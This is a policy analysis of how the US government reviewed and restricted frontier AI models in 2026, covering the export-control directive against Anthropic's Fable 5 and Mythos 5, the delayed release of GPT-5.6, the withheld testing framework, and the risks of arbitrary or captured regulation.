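# Designing government review of frontier AI models that is neither arbitrary nor captured

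## What pre-deployment review is, and what makes it arbitrary or captured

Pre-deployment review is a government's examination of an artificial intelligence model before the developer makes it generally available. It may end in approval, conditional approval, delay or refusal. Governments aim it at frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists four usual traits of these models: they serve many purposes, they are expensive to develop, people can misuse their capabilities, and their risks can spread through whole systems.

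None of those traits gives officials a threshold to apply, so the early rules used training computation instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that several governments settled on about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as the point where extra scrutiny begins, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until after it is trained. The United States has since tried a threshold based on hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models pass a classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

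Until recently, Belfield notes, governments heard about a new model when the public did, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. By then anyone might be using it. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and a head start of some weeks favours those fixing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar rationale for the order, saying it gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses. The value of early review also depends a good deal on how the developer plans to release the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies.

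### Testing, conditions and licences

Under voluntary testing, a developer gives officials early access to a model and keeps the right to release it regardless of what they find. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, does this testing. Its official page now uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the agreements and commentary of spring 2026 use the older one. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to the office since 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

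Approval with conditions goes further, allowing release if the developer first acts to reduce the risk. Belfield describes a "release gate" of this kind, at which a regulator could demand more tests, stronger deployment safeguards or further training before approving the model. Licensing makes it illegal to release a model without permission, whether or not the permission carries conditions. A duty to test is not by itself a licensing requirement. Carpenter and Ezell point to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report certain test results but did not link those results to an approval decision.

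On paper, the United States has only voluntary testing. The 2026 order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and an analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. But in June 2026 the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, as the Brennan Center (2026) recounts, and pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. It restricted Anthropic through export controls, which belong to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that decides which goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left, both concluded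 that the voluntary scheme was in fact a licensing scheme. The consequences for a developer that refuses matter more than what the scheme is called.

Two older American institutions are useful for comparison. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign acquisitions for national security risk, mostly in confidence, and often lets a deal proceed under binding conditions.

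### Arbitrary decisions

In ordinary speech, a decision is arbitrary when the person it affects could not have predicted it and cannot find out the reason for it. This happens when an official treats similar cases differently, applies a standard that nobody outside the office knew, or gives no reasons. The "arbitrary and capricious" test in the US Administrative Procedure Act (APA) has its own criteria.

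The complaints of 2026 mostly used "arbitrary" in its ordinary sense. Axios' *AI+ Government* described case-by-case interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the government's justification for restricting Anthropic's model rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation, and that the industry could not reasonably have expected export controls. These objections would stand even if the officials were right about the danger, because a correct refusal can still be arbitrary. A rule can also be clear, public and evenly applied but still bad, for instance because the largest companies arranged it to suit themselves. This second fault is called capture.

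### Capture, by whom

The usual starting point for discussions of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it has been associated with the idea ever since. Stigler saw control over the entry of rivals as one of the main things an industry wants from the state. In his best-known example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938. A government that licenses the release of frontier models also controls entry, so his suspicion applies with little adjustment.

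Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They think Stigler set far too low a standard of proof when he inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, since every regulation benefits someone. To prove capture, one must state what the public interest was, in terms that could turn out to be mistaken, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry sought the move and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A developer's profit from a strict testing rule is therefore not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, where the public would do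 better to abolish the scheme or replace it entirely.

"Public interest" is the difficult term in defining capture. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. In mid-2026 there was no such statute on pre-deployment evaluation of frontier models, only proposed bills, so anyone alleging capture could not show a departure from an enacted purpose.

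These authors mainly have in mind capture by the regulated industry as a whole. The frontier developers might together soften the tests, or support requirements that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Capture by one competitor differs because the victim is another regulated company. Stigler gives an example from the early 1930s, when railways faced competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. He also found that weight limits were looser in states where the average rail haul was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less.

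The same thing could happen to a model review if one laboratory steered officials against another's product. But a rival's warning may be true, and the rival may be one of the few organisations able to tell. Carpenter has suggested that much of AI regulation may eventually consist of laboratories and their models monitoring one another. A reviewer would lose expertise by refusing to hear competitors, but relying on them risks the kind of trouble the railways caused.

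Politicisation, the capture of a review by political leaders, means using it to reward or punish companies for reasons unrelated to the risk. Stigler mentions in passing that the state may single out an industry for "alien purposes", but the Carpenter and Moss definition does not cover this case because it requires intent on the industry's side. Critics made this charge in June 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials were more hostile to Anthropic than frightened by its model, after a dispute of almost a year over military uses of the company's systems. The dispute gave officials a motive, but it does not show that the motive led to the decision. If the Carpenter and Moss standard of proof must be met before companies are accused of capture, it should also be met before a government is.

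### Speed, confidentiality and legitimacy

A developer wants a quick answer because a frontier model does not stay at the frontier for long. The government may want one too because it fears falling behind foreign rivals. The 2026 order allows officials up to 30 days with a model before it goes to other trusted partners. In that time they can run tests, but they can hardly also publish a proposal, collect comments from outsiders, give the developer a proper chance to answer, and then reconsider. Participation costs money even when there is time for it. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal review, including delay.

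There are two good reasons for confidentiality. Developers have trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would show other attackers how to do it. The order therefore provides for nondisclosure terms and a classified benchmark. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether similar models were treated similarly. In the United States, secrecy has also gone well beyond what these reasons justify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finished its testing framework in August but had not published it. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

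Legitimacy here means that the company under review and the public that bears the risk have grounds to accept the decision even when they dislike it. Both need a chance to be heard, which takes time, and a check by people other than the reviewer, who need information to carry it out. A review that is as fast and secret as possible will therefore not be legitimate, however competent its testers are.

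Speed and secrecy conflict with careful, open review, but only some parts of a review need them. Officials can write the general rules slowly and in public, and move quickly when they review an individual model. They can publish deadlines and the name of the official who decides, while keeping secret any newly found software flaws and the test questions, which a developer could use to train a model.

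### The comparison with drug approval

Before the president signed the order, some administration officials had likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Carpenter (2024), a historian of the agency, had examined the comparison two years earlier in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The paper defines an FDA-style system as one in which the regulator requires a firm to run experiments on its product before marketing it, and uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may market it. Such a system needs both the testing and the veto, because a veto alone is only a barrier to entry.

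Pre-deployment review works for drugs because a molecule is the same from one patient to the next, the regulator knows the sponsor and can watch the trials, and the possible harms are mostly familiar. AI models meet several of these conditions poorly. For example, it is unclear whether a cheaply adapted version of an approved model is a new product. Treating every adaptation as new would create so many products that inspectors, with their attention divided, would miss real dangers, while treating adaptations as already approved would let dangerous ones escape review.

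Carpenter's deeper worry concerns the counting of harm. He borrows a simple model from insurance, in which total harm up to time *t* is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y<sub>N(t)</sub>,

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one of them. To use the formula a regulator needs some idea of how the costs are distributed. For liver damage from medicines, doctors have that from long experience: they can define a case, count the cases and follow what happens to the patients. For a catastrophe caused by AI there is no such sample. Nor has anyone sorted the possible events into separate classes whose probabilities add up, which ordinary statistics takes for granted. Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", meaning war games and written scenarios of harms that have not yet happened, and adds at once that imagining the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive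 response.

He also doubts that enforcement would work. Even the FDA struggles with it. Its 2008 drug approvals came with 85 follow-up studies, and five years later companies had completed their commitments on 26 of them.

Other features suit approval better. If frontier development stays expensive, there will be few developers to watch, and their use of computing power may reveal an unreported project. Drug companies behave well in front of the FDA because they will soon need its approval for the next product, and the same would presumably hold for companies that release models every few months. That dependence would also give a reviewer with other motives a lot of leverage. Carpenter expected AI regulation to be easier to reverse than drug regulation, since no professions or insurers have formed around it yet. He thought a government might start with registration and reporting and learn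 from them. Federal drug law also developed in stages, allowing officials to remove bad drugs from the market in 1906 but requiring approval before sale only in 1938.

Nearly three years on, the measurement problem looks smaller in places. The 2026 order confines its threshold to hacking, where a test can record whether the model broke into the system. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported a new benchmark, DualChem, for risks in chemistry. These tests measure what a model can do, which still doesn't establish how much harm will follow. Carpenter and Ezell also caution that testers look for what they have already imagined. Regulators stress-tested the financial system before 2008 but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

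### The case against any gate

Some critics oppose any approval gate. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that if the government stands between a developer and its revenue, it can ask for concessions, and its requests will grow. This year's condition is a safeguard against cyber weapons, but a later administration might ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China as a precedent, where an algorithm registry and security assessments became a licensing regime once regulators began to withhold approval until models satisfied them ideologically. Loesel instead proposes voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law.

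RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory. OpenAI complied with the government's request over GPT-5.6 but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

The argument about leverage is strong, and anyone designing a review should have an answer to it, but it supports the voluntary alternative less clearly. The administration put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 without any licensing statute, under an order that disclaimed licensing. Declining to create a formal approval process evidently does not remove the government's leverage, and may only leave it without a procedure. The Congressional Research Service also notes that under voluntary testing a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the time may be too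 short to find the risk. Loesel's side can fairly reply that a statute would make the power permanent, whereas an improvised power is open to challenge. Just Security expected the courts to frustrate any permitting scheme that lacked plausible statutory backing.

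## How the United States reviewed frontier models in 2026

The United States restricted two companies' models before it had finished writing its procedure for reviewing them. Both restrictions had ended by 9 July 2026, about three weeks before the procedure was ready.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June after weeks of infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Center for American Progress traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

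Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development counted as a covered frontier model, and the NSA's director would answer after consulting other officials. The government would have access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The model would then go to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer would choose together, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure before the model became more widely available.

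The order limited how long the government could have access, but it set no deadline for officials to report their findings and no rule for what should happen if they found something alarming. It also did not require anyone to publish the framework.

The clause disclaiming licensing is also narrower than it appears. It stops anyone from reading section 3 as a source of licensing power, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers that departments already hold under other laws. Section 5 also denies everybody a right to enforce the order in court. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls that followed a "stark contradiction" of the order. They contradicted what companies had understood from it, but the Commerce Department could impose them without breaching the order's wording.

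### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of partners who defend software against attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that company staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

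Amazon, a rival that also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, then reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to notify a single company that a specified export now needs a licence. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

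The directive took effect at once, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day and left its older models running.

The shutdown affected people nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Four days later the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter warning Lutnick that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the whole industry. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to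 Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown agreed that the action was new and doubted that existing export law covers remote access to a model at all.

It is still hard to establish exactly what Anthropic had done wrong or failed to do. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the weakness. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name a danger without giving facts to support it. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported a further concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. Repairing Fable's safeguards would not address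 that concern, so a company facing both complaints would need to know which one it had to answer to get its product back.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, which exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not say what that involved. He also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*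 (2026).

Some sources date the end of the episode to 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Others date it to 1 July, when users regained access, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it acknowledged that the filter would also refuse more harmless requests. The company maintained that the weakness had been minor, because less capable models, including competitors' models, could already do everything in Amazon's report. It added that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an incentive to describe CAISI's opinion favourably. If its account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had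 prompted the government to suspend the model.

Anthropic also publicly committed to give government testers earlier access to new models, assign staff to help them, share reports of misuse before publishing them, and set aside significant computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. Neither side has said whether any of the commitments was a condition for lifting the controls. Loesel's warning that a gatekeeper's requests tend to grow applies here even if all the commitments were good ideas, because Anthropic made them while the government was keeping its main product off the market.

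### The Legion lawsuit

The only court challenge to the directive came from a customer of Anthropic. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the directive set aside, and said it would seek an order halting enforcement in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot win back competitive position lost during a suspension. Mayer Brown reports that Legion also argued that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority.

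Anthropic did not join the suit. When The Next Web asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case, presumably because there was no longer an order to set aside. The courts therefore never decided whether the directive was lawful. This is likely to happen whenever a suspension is short, which makes it hard to rely on the courts to check this kind of power. The company with the best claim will often be negotiating with the officials it would have to sue, and if its customers sue instead, the suspension may end before a court rules.

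### The delay of GPT-5.6

Anthropic's case was, strictly speaking, a recall, because the model was already on sale. The government's treatment of OpenAI came closer to pre-deployment review. OpenAI had been showing officials the abilities of its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the directive to Anthropic. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked the company to limit the first release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the request attributed it to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

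On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted Mythos's trusted partners, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and promised general release in the coming weeks.

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model. OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

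The White House objected to the words "green light", though Fortune reports that OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light from government leaders. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the timing of releases was up to the companies. The official was legally correct, since OpenAI could have declined the request. But OpenAI probably did not feel free to decline, because Lutnick had wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and the company had just watched him remove a competitor's product from the market.

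It is also unclear which official made the decision. Press accounts mention two White House offices, the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and CAISI. The executive order had given the NSA director the power to designate covered models, but these accounts do not mention the director. A developer that wanted to contest the delay would have had trouble knowing whom to approach.

### The withheld framework

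On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete and had met its deadline, but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the final version with companies invited to the White House. Uninvited developers had to rely on the press for information, and Semafor reported that some in the industry feared these developers would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them.

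Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed at the meetings, that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government must keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Several officials, rather than a single office, will take part in a review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models instead of early versions. A reviewer learns more from a nearly finished model, but the developer then has little time to change anything before the planned launch.

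The framework exempts open models, whose weights cannot be withdrawn once published, although the text of the order makes no such exception. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the companies they were considering whether to include open models.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the aim of the suit. In September the organisation narrowed its request to a few kinds of document, including the framework, the list of trusted partners and any statement of the scheme's legal authority. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reports that the government reached an agreement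 with Protect Democracy that month but still declined to produce the key documents.

The refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the accompanying index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, so the government had finished it a few days before the announcement. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information. In August, however, the White House official had defended the secrecy by saying officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, in which case the government would have reason to release the rest.

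In early December 2026 the White House had still not published the framework. The public knew its title and length from the index, and its contents only from people who attended the meetings.

### The government's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the directive before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reported the hearing. Members asked about a report in The Wall Street Journal that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. According to Axios, the administration also believed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously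 when Amazon raised the problem.

Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine ordinary applications for export licences, but they do not have to sign an is-informed letter. A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that if a model can give serious help to an attacker, every hour of access matters, and the government cannot take the help back. An official who must first get several departments to agree, or publish a proposal and wait for comments, will act too late. On this view, the government should suspend access, investigate while the product is off the market, and then lift or narrow the restriction.

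Events in June roughly followed that order. Organisations defending critical systems began to regain access to Mythos after two weeks, and everyone could use Fable again less than a week later. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, cited how quickly the government had addressed its concerns. Mayer Brown's lawyers had doubts about the legal basis, but accepted that Commerce had used the tools available against what it saw as a significant threat and could still publish a more precise control later.

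This defence justifies the first few days better than the following two weeks. Acting quickly means acting on incomplete evidence, so a suspension should be reviewed more fully soon afterwards, preferably by someone who did not order it. In this case the commerce secretary imposed the restriction, negotiated its removal, chose who was exempt and decided when the danger had passed. The argument from urgency also depends on how much the weakness added to what attackers could already do. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do the same work, removing Fable protected nobody. If CAISI found something more serious, the government could have shown Anthropic its evidence in confidence without revealing it to attackers.

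Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. That undermines the White House's description of the scheme as voluntary. He expected the government to write more rules for model releases, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

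### Critics from several sides

Free-market critics objected early. The Foundation for American Innovation essay says its charge of licensing dates from the signing of the order, before either restriction. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the directive a significant escalation in the "politicization of AI". Thierer also blamed Anthropic for inviting controls on frontier models for years. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, said Anthropic's chief executive had brought the trouble on himself by "fear mongering".

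Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained more specifically that the government had loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China but was now denying Anthropic's models to allies who relied on Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems. A rule aimed at Chinese and Russian military intelligence could have left those allies' access intact.

On the left, the Center for American Progress focused on how a president could misuse a secret list of trusted partners. In its hypothetical example, the government gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuses it to the Democrats, and nobody finds out. The Center conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours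 enforceable federal rules, complained that the public could not rely on a rulebook that only technology companies had read.

The criticism in Congress also came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican from Texas, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

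Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also proposed a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards, based on how much new ability a weakness gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. If such a scale had been agreed, the dispute over Amazon's report would at least have been about a score. The critics agree much less about the remedy. Thierer wants less control over models, while the Center for American Progress wants Congress to set out the power in law and limit it.

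The most serious allegation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, a dispute that had already put the company on a national security blacklist. OpenAI's treatment is evidence against a purely political explanation, because it had signed a Pentagon contract and still had to delay a model of similar ability. But officials sent OpenAI a request, while they sent Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. The dispute may explain that difference, or it may be that Anthropic was already selling Fable and OpenAI was not yet selling GPT-5.6.

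### The alleged failures of design

In the table, "documented" means an official text or statement establishes the fact, or both sides accept it. "Disputed" means the accounts conflict, or the claim rests on evidence the public cannot check.

| Alleged failure | Standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce imposed the controls without interagency review | Documented | Kessler confirmed it to Congress and said that no such review was necessary (S&P Global). |
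| The government restricted models before it had a framework, then kept the framework secret | Documented | The restrictions ended by 9 July. The framework dates from 31 July, and the government has withheld all of it (Bot Mutiny). |
| The directive was broader than the danger | Scope documented, need disputed | It covered all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's staff. Officials have not explained publicly why a narrower order would have failed. |
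| Anthropic never received the evidence against its model | Disputed | Anthropic reports verbal evidence only (Anthropic). Kessler says that the government made its own assessment. |
| A rival steered the decision | Disputed | Both sides accept that Amazon found the weakness. Kessler denies that a phone call decided the matter. |
| The government reversed its own approval of Fable 5 | Disputed | One unnamed person close to Anthropic says that officials had approved the release (Dawn). |
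| The administration was punishing Anthropic | Disputed | The earlier quarrel supplies a motive. The similar delay of GPT-5.6 counts against it. |
| Voluntary review is compulsory in practice | Disputed | The White House denies that companies need permission (Axios). Kessler has warned companies that stay outside the process. |
| No single official answers for a decision | Disputed | Unnamed sources describe a review shared among several officials (Axios). The unpublished framework may assign responsibility more clearly. |

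## Giving the reviewer legal authority

In June 2026, no law connected the US government office that could test frontier models with the one that could restrict them. CAISI needed a developer's consent to test a model, while the Bureau of Industry and Security could require a licence without any testing. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, pointed out that nobody had published a standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

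A legislature has reason to grant the power to test a model separately from the power to restrict it, because the two affect a developer differently. A tester needs access to the model, perhaps to its weights and training data, and to staff who can explain it. Providing this access takes some of the developer's time and reveals some of its secrets. A restriction can take away the developer's main source of income and may also limit speech, so it needs a stated standard, a finding of fact and a way to appeal.

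A government that can only test models may find a serious danger and be unable to stop the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may release on schedule if CAISI misses its deadline. Such a requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Testing alone still has some value, because most developers would presumably rather fix a dangerous flaw than be known to have ignored it.

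A government that can restrict a model but cannot make its developer hand over information has to act on whatever evidence reaches it, such as a competitor's report, even if the developer has material that would settle the question.

### Borrowing export law

The directive to Anthropic rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations made under it. Commerce usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, but it can skip that step by sending an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

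Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits badly, because the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer, and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

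Even if Commerce could control the models, a licence requirement would apply only to exports. An export usually means sending something out of the country, but the law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". A company that shows controlled source code to a German engineer in San Francisco has therefore exported it to Germany.

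Whether using Fable was a deemed export depends on the meaning of "release". A foreign employee of Anthropic who works directly with the weights has probably received the technology. A customer has not, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the customer receives only answers to prompts. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. On that reading, Commerce could stop foreign staff from handling the weights but had no authority over foreigners in the United States who only typed questions. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the model.

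Commerce's best answer is distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the replies. If access lets a rival copy a model's abilities, perhaps access amounts to release. The concern is more than theoretical, since Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories distil its models. But Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. That comparison is good but not decisive. Distillation also requires many questions, so it would justify a limit on bulk use more easily than a ban on a single prompt.

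Rozenshtein offers another theory, in which the model's answer is itself the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Sending them to a user abroad would then be an export in the ordinary sense. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and most answers are harmless. To justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones, which was the point the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

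Some evidence suggests that Congress did not think existing law went this far. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that the House saw a gap in existing law. The export control list also had no entry that applied. The Biden administration had planned one for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The sanctions law that the Treasury administers already covers some cloud services sold to Russia, but it forbids controls on "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that Fable is such material.

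Even if a court accepted Commerce's theory in full, export law would be a poor basis for reviewing models because it depends on the user's nationality. It gives officials no power to examine a model, and it cannot stop a release to Americans. Fable disappeared in the United States only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked passports could have blocked foreign users and kept selling to everyone else, including American criminals.

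### Asking, with pressure behind the request

A government that lacks a statute can ask companies to take part in review voluntarily. Companies may have their own reasons to agree. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) emphasises that by joining the voluntary scheme, the leading developers help choose the trusted partners and write the rules, and gain some of the government's authority while smaller rivals remain outside it. Such agreement is genuine, but it creates a risk of capture.

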